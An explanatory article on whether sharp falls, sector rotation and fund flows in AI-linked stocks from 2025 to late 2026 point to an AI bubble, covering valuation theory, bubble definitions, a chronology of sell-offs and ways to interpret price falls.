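# Stock Sell-Offs, Sector Rotation and Fund Flows as Evidence of an AI Bubble

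## What a bubble is and which stocks count as AI stocks

An AI bubble would be a period in which investors pay far more for companies tied to artificial intelligence than those companies will ever earn for them. Talk of one began after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and the shares of chipmakers, cloud companies and other AI suppliers began a long rise. Those shares have since dropped sharply several times, and each time some commentators have said the bubble was bursting. They say the same of sector rotation, in which technology shares lag while other industries gain, and of changes in fund flows, the money investors pay into funds minus the money they withdraw.

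How strongly sell-offs, sector rotation and fund flows suggest an AI bubble depends partly on what "bubble" means, which economists disagree about. It also depends on which companies count as AI companies, since a list can include both Nvidia and an electric utility.

### Fundamental value

A share entitles its owner to part of the cash a company pays out in future. A dollar next year is worth less than a dollar now, because the owner could have earned a return in the meantime and because the payment may never come. Fundamental value is what all the expected payments are worth today:

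P = D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + D₃/(1 + r)³ + …

P is the value of one share. D₁ is the cash its owner expects after one year, D₂ after two years, and so on. The discount rate, r, is the annual return investors require, which rises with interest rates and the share's risk.

Most people plan to sell their shares long before the payments end, but the value of a share still generally depends on those payments. *Understanding Asset Prices* (2013), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's economics Nobel, starts with an investor who collects one dividend and then sells. The sale price depends on what the next buyer expects to collect, which depends on the buyer after that, and so on until only dividends remain. This reasoning requires the discounted resale price to shrink toward zero as the sale moves further into the future. If everyone expects the price itself to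 keep growing as fast as the discount rate, a share can trade above the value of its dividends without anybody making a mistake, which economists call a rational bubble.

When payments grow by the same percentage every year, the endless sum collapses into a short formula:

P = D₁ / (r − g)

Here g is the annual growth rate. OpenStax's *Dividend Discount Models (DDMs)*, a chapter of a free finance textbook, gives the example of a share that pays $5 this year, with payments growing 4% a year and investors requiring an 8% return. Next year's payment is $5.20, the gap between r and g is four percentage points, and the share is worth $130. If investors require 9%, the value falls to $104. If they still require 8% but expect 5% growth, it rises to $175. The value depends mainly on the gap between r and g, which is narrowest for the companies that investors expect to grow fastest.

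The formula gives no usable value when g reaches r or when a company pays no dividend. Analysts instead forecast the cash a company could pay out after its investments, with fast growth for some years and slower growth afterward. AI companies are still hard to value this way because their capital expenditure, the money they spend on chips and data centers, reduces the cash available now. More of their value therefore depends on forecasts for distant years.

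### Three definitions of a bubble

Economists usually define a bubble as a period when prices are well above fundamental value. To show that one exists, an analyst needs a forecast of future cash flows and a discount rate. A bubble doesn't have to end in a crash. Overpriced shares could stay flat for ten years while profits catch up, and the starting price would still have been too high.

Eugene Fama, a University of Chicago economist who shared the 2013 Nobel prize, used a stricter definition in his Nobel lecture, *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing* (2013). He defined a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline", which means somebody has to identify it beforehand by a method that beats chance. Fama doubts that anyone can. The lecture found "no reliable evidence that stock market price declines are ever predictable", a passage quoted in Alpha Architect's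 *Are Stock Market Bubbles Identifiable*. In a podcast interview, Joseph Walker's *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?*, he complained that people who use the word are identifying bubbles with hindsight.

Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) tested this in *Bubbles for Fama*. They found 40 cases since 1928 in which the shares of a US industry had at least doubled in two years and had also beaten the market by 100 percentage points. Over the next two years, those industries earned about as much as the market on average, as Fama argued. But 21 of the 40 crashed, meaning that they fell by at least 40% within two years. The average return stayed close to the market's because other industries kept rising. Health stocks, for example, had doubled by April 1978 and then rose by more than 65% a year for another three years. So a steep rise makes a crash more likely, even though it doesn't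 make the average return worse. Forty cases is a small sample, and it is effectively smaller because four of them are parts of the same dot-com boom.

The third definition comes from history. Kindleberger, in *Anatomy of a Typical Crisis*, a chapter of his book *Manias, Panics and Crashes*, calls a bubble an upward price movement lasting fifteen to forty months "that then implodes". Charles Kindleberger, an economic historian at MIT, took the stages from the economist Hyman Minsky:

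1. An outside shock, which Minsky called a displacement, raises expected profits in some part of the economy. In the 1920s it was cars and electrification, and in the 1990s information technology.
2. Lenders grow more confident and credit expands.
3. Rising prices attract people who buy only to resell, and the boom becomes a mania. Early owners sell to the newcomers.
4. Buyers become less eager. A bankruptcy, a fraud or a sharp price fall sets off a rush to sell, which may turn into a panic.

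Evidence for this pattern is about behavior: how fast credit is growing, who is buying and whose money they are using. Quinn and Turner, in *The Bubble Triangle* (2020), adopt Kindleberger's definition because it takes no position on what causes bubbles. They accept the drawback that nobody can be certain of a bubble until it is over.

If AI shares fell by half, Kindleberger would see the collapse as completing the pattern and helping to make the episode a bubble. Fama would ask who had forecast it and how often the same method had raised false alarms. Someone who compares prices with fundamental value would have to check whether the value had fallen too, since bad news about future profits can halve a price that was reasonable the day before.

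### The joint-hypothesis problem

Calling a share overpriced means comparing its price with a model of what the price should be. When the two disagree, the market or the model may be wrong, so every test of whether the market has priced something correctly also tests the model. Economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem, and Fama drew attention to it in 1970.

*The Dividend Discount Model*, a set of teaching slides by Aswath Damodaran, who teaches finance at New York University, shows how much a valuation depends on its assumptions. He valued the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, at the end of 2000, when it stood at 1,320. He assumed that dividends would grow 7.5% a year for five years and 5.5% a year after that, and that investors required an annual return of 9.1%. This gave a value of 526, so the market looked overpriced by a factor of two and a half. He then doubled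 the starting dividend, because companies were paying out only about half the cash they could have, and cut the extra return that investors demand for holding shares from 4% to 3%, its level in the 1960s. With these changes, the value rose to about 1,460, and the same market looked roughly 10% too cheap.

By October 2002 the index had lost about 40%. The fall alone doesn't show that the lower figure was right, because it could also reflect the recession and the run of accounting scandals that came in between, which changed what investors could reasonably expect.

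Longer-run evidence has the same problem. Robert Shiller, who shared the 2013 prize with Fama, found that the market tends to do badly for several years after prices have been high relative to earnings. Investors may have been too optimistic, or they may have felt safe and knowingly accepted lower returns, in which case the prices were right. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes research programs based on each explanation.

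The problem goes away when two securities carry rights to identical payments, because they should have the same price under any model. Researchers have found mispricing this way, for instance when shares in Royal Dutch Shell traded at different prices in the United States and the Netherlands. No other security carries rights to the same payments as Nvidia's shares, so any claim that Nvidia is overpriced rests on a forecast and should be judged by how believable that forecast is.

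### Overpricing, crashes and disappointing technology

People who call AI a bubble may mean that AI shares cost too much, that a crash is near, or that the technology will disappoint. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

Overpricing is a poor guide to when prices will fall. Shiller warned about high US share prices in December 1996, and prices then doubled before they fell. In the 21 industry crashes that Greenwood and colleagues studied, prices peaked on average six months after the run-up first met the study's threshold, having risen another 30% by then. An investor who spotted the danger and immediately bet on a fall could have lost a lot of money before it came.

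Investors can lose money even when a technology succeeds. For example, investors who require an 8% annual return will pay $260 for a share that pays $5.20 next year if they expect its payments to grow 6% a year forever. If the payments grow 4% a year instead, the share was worth only $130, so the buyers paid twice its value even though the business grew every year.

A transformative technology can come with a bubble, as the internet did. The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index, lost 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and didn't regain its peak until 2015, even as internet use spread almost everywhere. Quinn and Turner list railways, bicycles, automobiles and fiber optics among the other examples. They add that a bubble can fund projects that a fully efficient market would have given less money, so the public may benefit from projects that lost shareholders money. Better AI models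 therefore don't rule out overpriced AI shares, and a bad month for chip stocks is poor evidence about what the models can do.

### Which shares count as AI shares

AI-linked equities are listed shares whose price depends heavily on AI spending or AI revenue. They fall into layers, and money passes from one layer to another. The last row of the table instead lists companies that AI may harm, which commentators often discuss alongside AI-linked equities.

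| Layer | Examples | Why AI affects the share price |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers and their suppliers | Nvidia, Broadcom, TSMC, Micron | They sell processors, memory and manufacturing services for AI data centers |
| Hyperscalers (very large cloud companies) | Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet | They spend heavily on data centers and rent out the computing power |
| Specialist data-center firms | CoreWeave, Nebius | They rent out AI chips, often using borrowed money and relying on a few big customers |
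| Listed AI developers | Zhipu, MiniMax | They sell access to their own models |
| Large shareholders of AI developers | SoftBank | Its value moves with that of its stake in OpenAI |
| Software firms that AI may harm | Salesforce, Adobe | Customers may replace their products with AI |

The layers don't always move together, because one company's spending is another's revenue. If Microsoft announced that it would build fewer data centers, Nvidia's expected sales would fall, but Microsoft would have more cash left over. Unlike shares in the other layers, software shares can fall because investors expect AI to work well enough to replace the firms' products. Some companies also belong in several rows. Alphabet, for example, designs chips, rents out data centers and develops the Gemini models.

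Because it is unclear which companies count as AI stocks, any figure for their share of the market is imprecise. In *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, market analyst Jim Bianco (2026) put the share at 48.68% of the S&P 500's market value in October 2026. He used a list of 41 companies drawn from the work of Michael Cembalest at J.P. Morgan: 29 direct AI companies, eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment. He found that the group's share exceeded the peak concentration of every earlier boom on his chart except the nineteenth-century railroads. That comparison deserves some caution, because Bianco took a Bank of America chart and replaced its figure for the current period with one for his own, broader group, which makes the current share larger.

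The Business Times reported in June 2026, in *US tech stocks' market dominance presents new risks*, that the technology sector's share of the S&P 500 was well above its level in the dot-com bubble. This measure differs from the others because the official technology sector excludes Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, which the index classifies under retail and communications, and includes software companies that AI may hurt.

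### The indexes, and the words for a fall

Four indexes come up constantly in reports of AI sell-offs:

- The **S&P 500** covers about 500 large US companies from all industries.
- The **Nasdaq Composite** covers nearly all the shares listed on the Nasdaq exchange, where many technology companies trade.
- The **Nasdaq 100** covers about 100 of the largest Nasdaq companies outside finance.
- The **PHLX Semiconductor index** covers 30 chip companies whose shares trade in the United States.

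All four indexes weight companies by market value, which is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. However, the S&P 500 counts only shares that the public can trade, and the Nasdaq 100 and the PHLX index limit the weight of their largest members. If a company makes up 8% of an index, a 10% fall in its share price lowers the index by 0.8%. The hundred smallest companies in the S&P 500 could all rise on a day when Nvidia fell sharply and still not offset its effect on the index. By Bianco's figures, the S&P 500 would lose 9.7% if the 41 AI-related companies fell 20% and every other share price stayed the same. A headline about "the market" falling may therefore mostly reflect a fall in AI stocks. The chip index will usually fall much further in the same sell-off because it has no banks or food companies to steady it.

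Investors measure such falls as drawdowns, the percentage by which a price stands below its latest peak. An index that peaked at 5,000 and now stands at 4,400 has a drawdown of 12%. By convention, a drawdown of at least 10% is a correction and one of at least 20% is a bear market. These thresholds are round numbers with no theoretical basis, and the word "correction" is misleading because it suggests that the earlier price was wrong. A large rebound does not always mean that a decline has ended. Kindleberger counts six occasions in the 1990s when Tokyo share prices rose by more than 20% during a long decline.

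## The sell-offs in AI stocks, January 2025 to December 2026

AI-linked shares fell sharply about ten times between January 2025 and early December 2026. The table lists the main episodes, including the tariff sell-off of April 2025, which hit AI shares hard but began with trade policy. The triggers listed are those people named at the time, which may not be the main causes. Where a fall lasted days or weeks, the last two columns measure from its final day. A blank cell means too little time had passed by December 4, 2026.

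| Date | Index and leading stock moves | Trigger named at the time | One month later | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 27, 2025 | Nasdaq Composite −3.1%, Nvidia −17% | DeepSeek's cheap AI model | Composite −4% | Composite −10% |
| February 19 to April 8, 2025 | Nasdaq 100 −22.9% | US tariffs | Nasdaq 100 +17% | Nasdaq 100 +33% |
| October 29 to November 20, 2025 | Nasdaq 100 −8% | Doubts about AI valuations and spending | Nasdaq 100 +5% | No new record yet |
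| Early February 2026 | Software shares fell most | New AI tools for office work | No new record yet | New record by June 2 |
| March 27, 2026 | Nasdaq 100 more than 10% below its October 2025 record | War with Iran and higher oil prices | Above its low | New record by June 2 |
| July 1 to 29, 2026 | Chip index −6.3% on July 1; Nasdaq 100 11% below its June record by July 29 | Profit-taking after a record quarter for chip shares | Above its low | New record by October 6 |
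| October 29 to 30, 2026 | Alphabet −13%, Intel −29% | Disappointing company results | Nasdaq 100 down more than 4% | |
| November 5, 2026 | Nasdaq 100 −6.4%, AMD −17.3% | Election gains for opponents of data centers | Composite −0.5% | |
| November 16 to 20, 2026 | Nasdaq 100 −10.4%, Nvidia −23% | Doubts about AI spending; reported inquiry into Nvidia's accounts | | |
| November 25, 2026 | Nasdaq 100 −4.7% during the day; Composite −0.6% at the close | Inflation data and tariff plans | | |
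| December 4, 2026 | Composite nearly −2% and Nvidia −7.4% at midday | Doubts that AI sales can cover costs | | |

The rebounds aren't fully comparable, because some rows start from the bottom of a decline and others from the end of one bad day. The April 2025 row starts at the lowest close of the sell-off, so any measurement from there will show a gain, but nobody could have identified that low on the day.

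### 2025

On January 27, 2025, Nvidia lost 17% of its value, or almost $600 billion, then the largest one-day loss for any company. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had just released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests and seemed to have cost far less to train. Investors worried that AI companies would need fewer chips than expected. Losses outside technology were small, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, rose that day. Nvidia's shares didn't return to their earlier price until June, but tariffs caused much of the delay.

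President Trump announced tariffs on most US imports on April 2, 2025. By April 8 the Nasdaq 100 had closed 22.9% below its February record, and as of late November 2026 that was still its most recent close in a bear market, according to *Charlie Bilello Flags the Nasdaq 100's First Bear Market Since April 2025* (Lange, 2026). Nvidia's lowest close that month was 37% below its January record, although part of that loss dated from the DeepSeek sell-off. Trump paused many of the tariffs on April 9, the Nasdaq Composite gained 12% that day, and the Nasdaq 100 was setting new records by the end of June. Measured by closing prices, the deepest fall in technology shares in this period therefore came from trade policy, and it reversed once the policy changed.

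The November 2025 dip was milder. The Nasdaq 100 lost about 8% between October 29 and November 20 as investors questioned AI valuations and the borrowing behind new data centers. Nvidia reported strong results on November 19, and its shares rose about 5% the next morning but ended the day lower. The index never entered a correction, and a month later it had recovered more than half its loss.

### The corrections of spring and summer 2026

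Software shares led the next decline, in early February 2026, after Anthropic released tools that automate legal and other office work. The Nasdaq 100 then entered a correction on March 27, four weeks after the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, which had pushed up oil prices. The index reached its low a few days later, 12% below its record of October 29, 2025, according to MarketWatch's *Nasdaq-100 tumbles into its third correction this year as AI worries mount* (2026). It had set no new record since October, so the November dip, the software sell-off and the March correction count as one drawdown, though people gave a different reason for each.

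Chip shares then gained more than 80% in the first half of 2026, and the PHLX chip index had its best quarter ever. On July 1, the index dropped 6.3% while the Nasdaq 100 lost 1.5%. *Tech Selloff Drags S&P 500 (SPY) And Nasdaq (QQQ) Lower* (Prior, 2026) reports that investors were taking profits and moving into industrial companies, a shift one fund manager called "extremely healthy". The Nasdaq 100 entered a correction on July 29 and reached the correction's low the same day, 11% below its June 2 high.

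The index recovered from both the March and July corrections within about ten weeks, so neither marked the end of the AI boom. It was back at a record by June 2, 67 days after entering the first correction, and by October 6, 69 days after entering the second. It may have passed its old peaks before those dates.

The third correction of the year began on November 2. In *The Nasdaq-100 Is Doing Something It Did Only in 2000 and 2018*, Phillips (2026) found only two earlier years with three such falls, 2000 and 2018, using the price of QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 and began trading in 1999. The last fall of 2000 grew into a loss of 83%, and QQQ set no new high until 2016. The last fall of 2018 reached 23.2% in December, and QQQ was at a record again by April 2019. Across all 14 falls of at least 10% from a record with a full year of data afterward, QQQ was higher a year later in nine.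 The other five all came from two long declines, in 2000 and 2022, so the already small sample has fewer than 14 independent cases.

### October 2026

The Nasdaq 100 set its record close of 31,224.47 on October 6. Technology shares weakened over the following weeks, and the largest falls came when large companies published quarterly results. Alphabet's shares fell 13% on October 29, their worst day on record, after the company reported slower growth in search advertising, partly because people were using its AI search mode instead. Amazon reported that evening that its free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, had fallen sharply. Intel forecast a long slump in personal-computer sales because the AI boom had made memory chips expensive, and its shares fell 29% on October 30, also a record one-day drop. Lang and Uberti (2026) reported in *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew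 Deeper* that the Nasdaq Composite had its worst day since June and its worst month in more than a year.

On the following Monday, November 2, the Nasdaq 100 closed at 27,989.82, 10.4% below its record. Intel lost another 8.8%, which left it 57.4% below its June peak. The rest of the market was fairly calm, with the S&P 500 down 0.5% and most of its 11 sectors up.

### November 2026

US midterm elections took place on November 3, and several candidates who opposed new data centers won. Share prices first rose, with the Dow gaining 3% on November 4. The next day the S&P 500 fell 4.4%, its largest one-day drop since the tariff announcement of April 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, put the Composite's loss at 5.5% and the Nasdaq 100's at 6.4%, or roughly $2.3 trillion. The companies that supply data centers suffered most:

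- AMD, which competes with Nvidia in AI chips, fell 17.3%.
- CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 9.8%.
- Nvidia fell 9.3%.
- GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, fell 7.5%.

Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet, which pay for much of this equipment, lost only 2% to 4% each.

Prices recovered a little over the next week, even though Jensen Huang left his post as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12. The Composite closed at 25,136.27 on November 13 (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks close mixed*, 2026), 3.4% above its level after the November 5 fall.

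The worst week followed. On Tuesday, November 17, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year earlier and above the roughly $109 billion analysts had expected. The shares rose early the next day and then gave up the gain, as they had after the company's results a year before. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as Nvidia's post-earnings rally fizzles* (2026) also describes growing expectations of an interest-rate increase in December. On Thursday AI shares fell again, although Anthropic's shares rose on their first day of trading.

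On Friday, November 20, Nvidia fell 14% after reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was examining its accounting. AMD, Micron and Broadcom each lost more than 10%. The Composite closed down 5.28% at 22,617.73 and the S&P 500 closed down 3.70% at 6,910.39 (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens*, 2026). The S&P 500 had fallen for seven trading days in a row and lost more than 10% since October 6, its first correction since March 2025. *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* (Troise and Veiga, 2026) reports that the main Japanese and South Korean indexes also dropped more than 5% each.

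Over the whole week, the Nasdaq 100 lost 10.4% and the PHLX chip index lost 17.1%, its worst week since 2001. *Nasdaq 100 Briefly Slips Into a Bear Market* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology site, reports both figures without giving a source. The Nasdaq figure is close to the 10.5% loss that week in QQQ, a fund that tracks the index. The chip figure is harder to confirm but plausible, since *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) reports that Nvidia lost 23%.

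News reports disagreed about whether this week in November 2026 was the worst for technology shares since April 2025 or since March 2020. They differed because the losses were almost identical to those in the worst week of the April 2025 tariff sell-off. Based on closing prices, the Composite fell 10.02% in both weeks, and the November 2026 fall was larger by a few thousandths of a percentage point.

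Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on Monday, November 23. Nvidia's shares jumped 31%, and the Nasdaq 100 gained more than 6%. Before the jump, Nvidia had lost more than 40% since October 6. A share that has lost 40% must rise 67% to recover, so Nvidia was still at least a fifth below its peak.

AI shares fell again on Tuesday, and the market opened with steep losses on Wednesday, November 25. The events named in *Stocks tumble as AI sell-off deepens, Fed's preferred inflation gauge rises* (Betz, 2026) were a new inflation report and tariff proposals from the Trump administration. Headlines from that day don't reflect how the market closed. *AI rout drags Wall Street lower, S&P 500 slumps 2.7%* (Troise, 2026) gave an accurate figure for late morning, and the index fell as much as 3.2%, but it finished only 0.3% lower. The Nasdaq Composite lost 0.6%, according to Associated Press figures in *How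 major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (ABC News, 2026).

Stocks rose again on the Friday after Thanksgiving, completing Wall Street's best week in more than a year (Troise, *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week*, 2026). The Nasdaq 100 closed November at 27,065.43, about 8% above its level on November 20. By December 1 the S&P 500 had also regained nearly 7% (EconoTimes, *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak*, 2026). But the recovery was uneven, and on December 2 the S&P 500 and the Dow rose while the Composite and Nvidia fell.

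Chip shares dropped sharply again on December 4. *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Nvidia was down 7.36% and AMD about 7% at midday. The Nasdaq Composite closed at 24,187, according to Xinhua. That was 12.4% below its October record but 6.9% above its November 20 close, and almost exactly where it had stood after the fall of November 5.

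### Whether the Nasdaq 100 entered a bear market

Several reports in late November said the Nasdaq 100 had entered a bear market, and others said it had narrowly avoided one. A bear market is a fall of at least 20%, which analysts usually measure between closing prices. The index's record close was 31,224.47, so it had to close at or below 24,979.58 to enter a bear market.

The index never closed 20% below its record, the usual threshold for a bear market. Its lowest close, on November 20, was 19.84% below the record, about 50 points above that threshold. Earlier that day it had been 20.2% below the record. Charlie Bilello, a strategist at the investment firm Creative Planning, was referring to that intraday low when he wrote that the index had "crossed into bear market territory".

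The other days are easier to rule out:

- **October 7 to November 17:** Phillips found that QQQ's lowest close in this period was 14.8% below its record.
- **November 18 and 19:** The index lost 5.6% on November 20, so it must have closed about 15% below its record the day before. The Composite rose slightly on November 18.
- **November 23 to 25:** The index gained more than 6% on November 23. On November 25 it fell to roughly 20% below its record during trading, but then recovered most of the day's loss. The Composite, which contains all the same companies, closed 4.3% above its November 20 level.
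- **November 30 to December 4:** The index closed 13.3% below its record on November 30. The Composite's close on December 4 was also well above its November low.

Whether the decline counts as a bear market also depends on which peak is used. EconoTimes measures it from an October peak of 31,361, which is higher than the record close and is presumably the highest price reached during trading. The November 20 close was 20.2% below that peak, which counts as a bear market, but measured from the record close the decline was a correction. The Composite's decline is less ambiguous, since its lowest close was 18.1% below its record.

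### How concentrated the autumn losses were

Bloomberg calculated during trading on November 25 that six chip companies accounted for more than 60% of the Nasdaq 100's decline since its October peak. Nvidia alone accounted for about 23%, and the other five were Micron, Intel, AMD, Lam Research and Applied Materials. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) relayed Bloomberg's figures in *纳指100逼近熊市，8.5万亿美元灰飞烟灭* (2026), along with an estimate that the companies in the index had lost more than $8.5 trillion in market value.

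Large companies weigh more in the index, so a few of them can dominate the total even when many smaller ones are doing just as badly, and many were. On November 17 the newsletter Daily Chartbook published an issue titled *More than half of Nasdaq 100 members are in a bear market* (2026). The two findings are compatible, particularly since some members, such as software companies, had been falling since long before October.

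Bloomberg's figure also covers only the Nasdaq 100. The sell-off was narrow at first and then spread to the wider market. On November 17 QQQ was 13.5% below its record, but a fund tracking the S&P 500 was only 6.0% below. Over the next three trading days QQQ lost another 7.4% and the S&P 500 lost 5.9%. Ten of the S&P 500's 11 sectors fell on November 20, and only makers and sellers of everyday goods, such as food, gained. The Dow, which depends less on technology, lost 8.0% that week.

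The selling narrowed again within days. *Stocks Rally Off Lows Despite Inflation and AI Gloom* (Dittman, 2026) reports that eight sectors finished higher on November 25 while technology stayed weak. Investors were selling AI shares in particular for most of the autumn, except for about a week in mid-November when they sold almost everything.

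## What a sharp fall in prices can and cannot show

A fall in AI shares can mean that investors now expect AI companies to earn less. But the same shares can fall when nobody has changed their mind about AI. A price fall has three possible sources:

- **Lower expected cash flows.** Investors expect the companies to earn less, for instance because customers will buy fewer chips.
- **A higher discount rate.** Investors expect the same profits but require a higher annual return, because interest rates have risen or because they have become more worried about risk.
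- **Forced or hurried selling.** Some owners have to sell quickly, whatever they think of the companies, and others will only buy at a lower price.

Only lower expected cash flows directly revise the outlook for AI profits.

Suppose a share will pay $4 next year, its payments grow 4% a year and investors require an 8% return. It is worth 4/(0.08 − 0.04) = $100 by the formula for steady growth. If investors require 9% instead, it is worth 4/(0.09 − 0.04) = $80. The price has fallen 20% with no change in expected profit. If investors still require 8% but expect growth of 3%, the share is also worth $80, so the new price alone can't show whether the required return rose or expected growth fell.

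Someone who buys at $80 can expect to earn 9% a year after the rise in the discount rate, but only 8% after the cut in growth. Existing owners who reinvest their payments also earn the higher return after the discount rate rises, which makes up for their loss in about 24 years in this example.

A higher discount rate also lowers share values most for companies that investors expect to grow fast. A share that pays $4 a year forever, with no growth, is worth $50 at a discount rate of 8% and about $44 at 9%, a fall of only 11%. So if AI shares fall twice as far as food company shares, higher interest rates may still be the cause.

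### Cash-flow news and discount-rate news

Campbell and Shiller (1988), in *The Dividend-Price Ratio and Expectations of Future Dividends and Discount Factors*, worked out an approximate version of the present-value formula for growth and discount rates that change over time. Campbell (1991) used it in *A Variance Decomposition for Stock Returns* to split returns into two parts:

unexpected return ≈ cash-flow news − discount-rate news

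Cash-flow news is the change in expected dividend growth, summed over all future years, with distant years counting for less. Discount-rate news is the same sum for expected future returns. If investors expected a share to gain 1% this month and it lost 9%, cash-flow news minus discount-rate news must equal about −10%.

Researchers cannot observe either part, so they estimate both. In *Bad Beta, Good Beta*, Campbell and Vuolteenaho (2004) did this for the US market from 1929 to 2001. They forecast each month's return from the previous month's return, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, the market's price relative to ten years of earnings, and a measure of how cheap some small companies were compared with others. They counted changes in these forecasts as discount-rate news and the rest of the return as cash-flow news. Discount-rate news was about twice as variable as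 cash-flow news. In *What Drives Firm-Level Stock Returns?*, Vuolteenaho (2002) had found that cash-flow news was the more variable part for individual companies. The results differ because news about one company's profits largely averages out across a whole market. AI-linked stocks are somewhere between the two cases, since they represent many companies that depend on the same spending.

The split between cash-flow news and discount-rate news depends heavily on the forecasting model. If the model treats returns as unpredictable, it attributes every fall entirely to bad news about cash flows. If the model instead has high prices predicting low returns, as Shiller found, it forecasts higher returns after a fall and attributes much of the fall to discount rates. Chen and Zhao (2009), in *Return Decomposition*, showed that the results can change with the choice of forecasting variables. They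 also applied the method to US government bonds, whose payments are fixed, and it still produced a good deal of "cash-flow news".

The split has no separate term for forced selling or for a bubble. Expected returns improve both when forced sellers push a price below its value and when an overpriced share falls back to its fundamental value, so both falls count as discount-rate news. Even a perfect split therefore couldn't show that a fall had ended a bubble.

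### Event studies

An event study measures the effect of one piece of news on a share price. The usual steps are:

1. Choose the day on which the news became public and a window around it, often one to three days.
2. Use earlier data, such as a year of daily returns, to estimate how the share normally moves with the market.
3. Subtract the return this relationship predicts from the actual return. The difference is the abnormal return.
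4. Compare the abnormal return with the share's ordinary daily swings, to judge whether chance could explain it.

On November 9, 2026, Nvidia's board announced an independent investigation into Jensen Huang, then its chief executive. Remsburg (2026) reports in *Why the AI Selloff Got It Wrong* that Nvidia was down about 4% that morning while the Nasdaq 100 was up 3%. If Nvidia normally moved 1.5 times as much as the index (a figure chosen for illustration), its predicted return was 4.5% and its abnormal return was about −8.5%. Other chip shares were rising, so the fall was probably a response to news about Nvidia rather than about the sector.

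The market's response to the midterm elections is harder to interpret. Stocks had their best day in three months on November 4, the day after the vote, but lost more than that gain the next day, according to Associated Press' *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). An event study would find that investors welcomed the result if it covered only November 4, and the reverse if it covered both days. The choice of dates is a problem even for the DeepSeek sell-off, because the company released R1 a week before Nvidia's 17% fall.

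Event studies also work badly when several pieces of news arrive together. Nvidia's shares soared when it reinstated Huang on November 23, but Associated Press' *US stocks surge after Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia’s CEO* (2026) notes that futures prices had pointed to a higher market before the announcement. US oil prices also fell almost 4% that day. Because Nvidia is so large and its news moved so many other AI shares, subtracting the market's return removes part of the effect being measured.

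Researchers can partly separate the effect of one piece of news from other influences on share prices by comparing companies with different exposure to it. Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, ranked US companies by how much of their employees' work generative AI could affect. After the release of ChatGPT, the shares of the most exposed companies beat those of the least exposed by about 0.4% a day. Such a comparison removes the effect of news that affects every company equally, but it may not remove the effect of a change in interest rates, because AI companies are more sensitive to rates than most.

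### How forced selling deepens a fall

Borrowing can turn a small fall into a larger one. A fund might have $100 of its own money, borrow another $100 and buy $200 of shares. If the shares fall 10%, they are worth $180 and the fund's own money has shrunk to $80. To keep its debt no larger than its own money, the fund has to sell $20 of shares and repay $20 of the loan. Its selling pushes prices down further, which may force it and other indebted funds to sell more. A lender can also force a sale with a margin call, a demand for more cash or collateral when the value of the borrower's shares falls too close to the size of the loan.

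Some funds, even ones with no debt, sell because prices have become more volatile. A volatility-control fund holds fewer shares when prices swing more, to keep its own volatility steady. Stanciuc reports that on November 5 the VIX, an index of how volatile investors expect the S&P 500 to be, rose more than 65% to 27.45. A fund that aimed for 10% volatility and relied on the VIX would have cut its shares from about 60% of its money to 36%. Real funds often measure price swings over several weeks, so they sell more gradually.

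The effect is worse when many funds own the same shares. Coval and Stafford (2007), in *Asset Fire Sales (and Purchases) in Equity Markets*, studied US mutual funds between 1980 and 2004. When investors withdrew a lot of money from a fund, it usually had to sell some of its holdings. Shares that many such funds sold at once fell unusually far, then recovered over the following year or more. The recovery suggests that the selling itself had pushed prices down, because a fall caused by bad news about the companies should have lasted.

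Goldman Sachs estimates suggest that funds did a lot of this kind of selling in autumn 2026. Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund leverage hits five-year low amid AI selloff* reports that trend-following funds, which buy what has been rising and sell what has been falling, sold about $57 billion of shares in a month, and that hedge funds cut their borrowing to a five-year low. Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility* reports that volatility-control funds sold far more, about $400 billion between mid-October and late November.

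The trend-following figures come from the bank's models, and nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the sales. The effect of future sales is also hard to predict. On November 25 Hedgeweek reported a forecast that trend-following funds would sell another $68 billion of shares worldwide within five trading days. US shares rose on each of the next two trading days.

### Competing explanations of November 16 to 25, 2026

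News reports gave at least five explanations for the fall in share prices in late November, which included the worst week of the autumn. Each explanation has different implications for other shares, bonds and particular companies.

| Explanation | Shares outside AI | Bonds | Particular companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears about AI spending and how companies finance it | Little change, unless the wider economy suffers | Government bonds steady or higher; debt of weaker AI companies lower | Chip and equipment suppliers fall most |
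| Ten-year Treasury yields near 5% and Federal Reserve rate rises | Fall too | Government bonds fall | Fast-growing and heavily indebted companies fall most |
| Election gains for opponents of data centers | Little change | Little change | Suppliers fall more than the cloud companies that pay them |
| Jensen Huang's departure from Nvidia | Little change | Little change | Nvidia and its partners fall; its rival AMD may gain |
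| Anthropic's IPO | Fall slightly if investors sell them to raise cash | Fall slightly for the same reason | Other AI shares fall around the sale and then recover |

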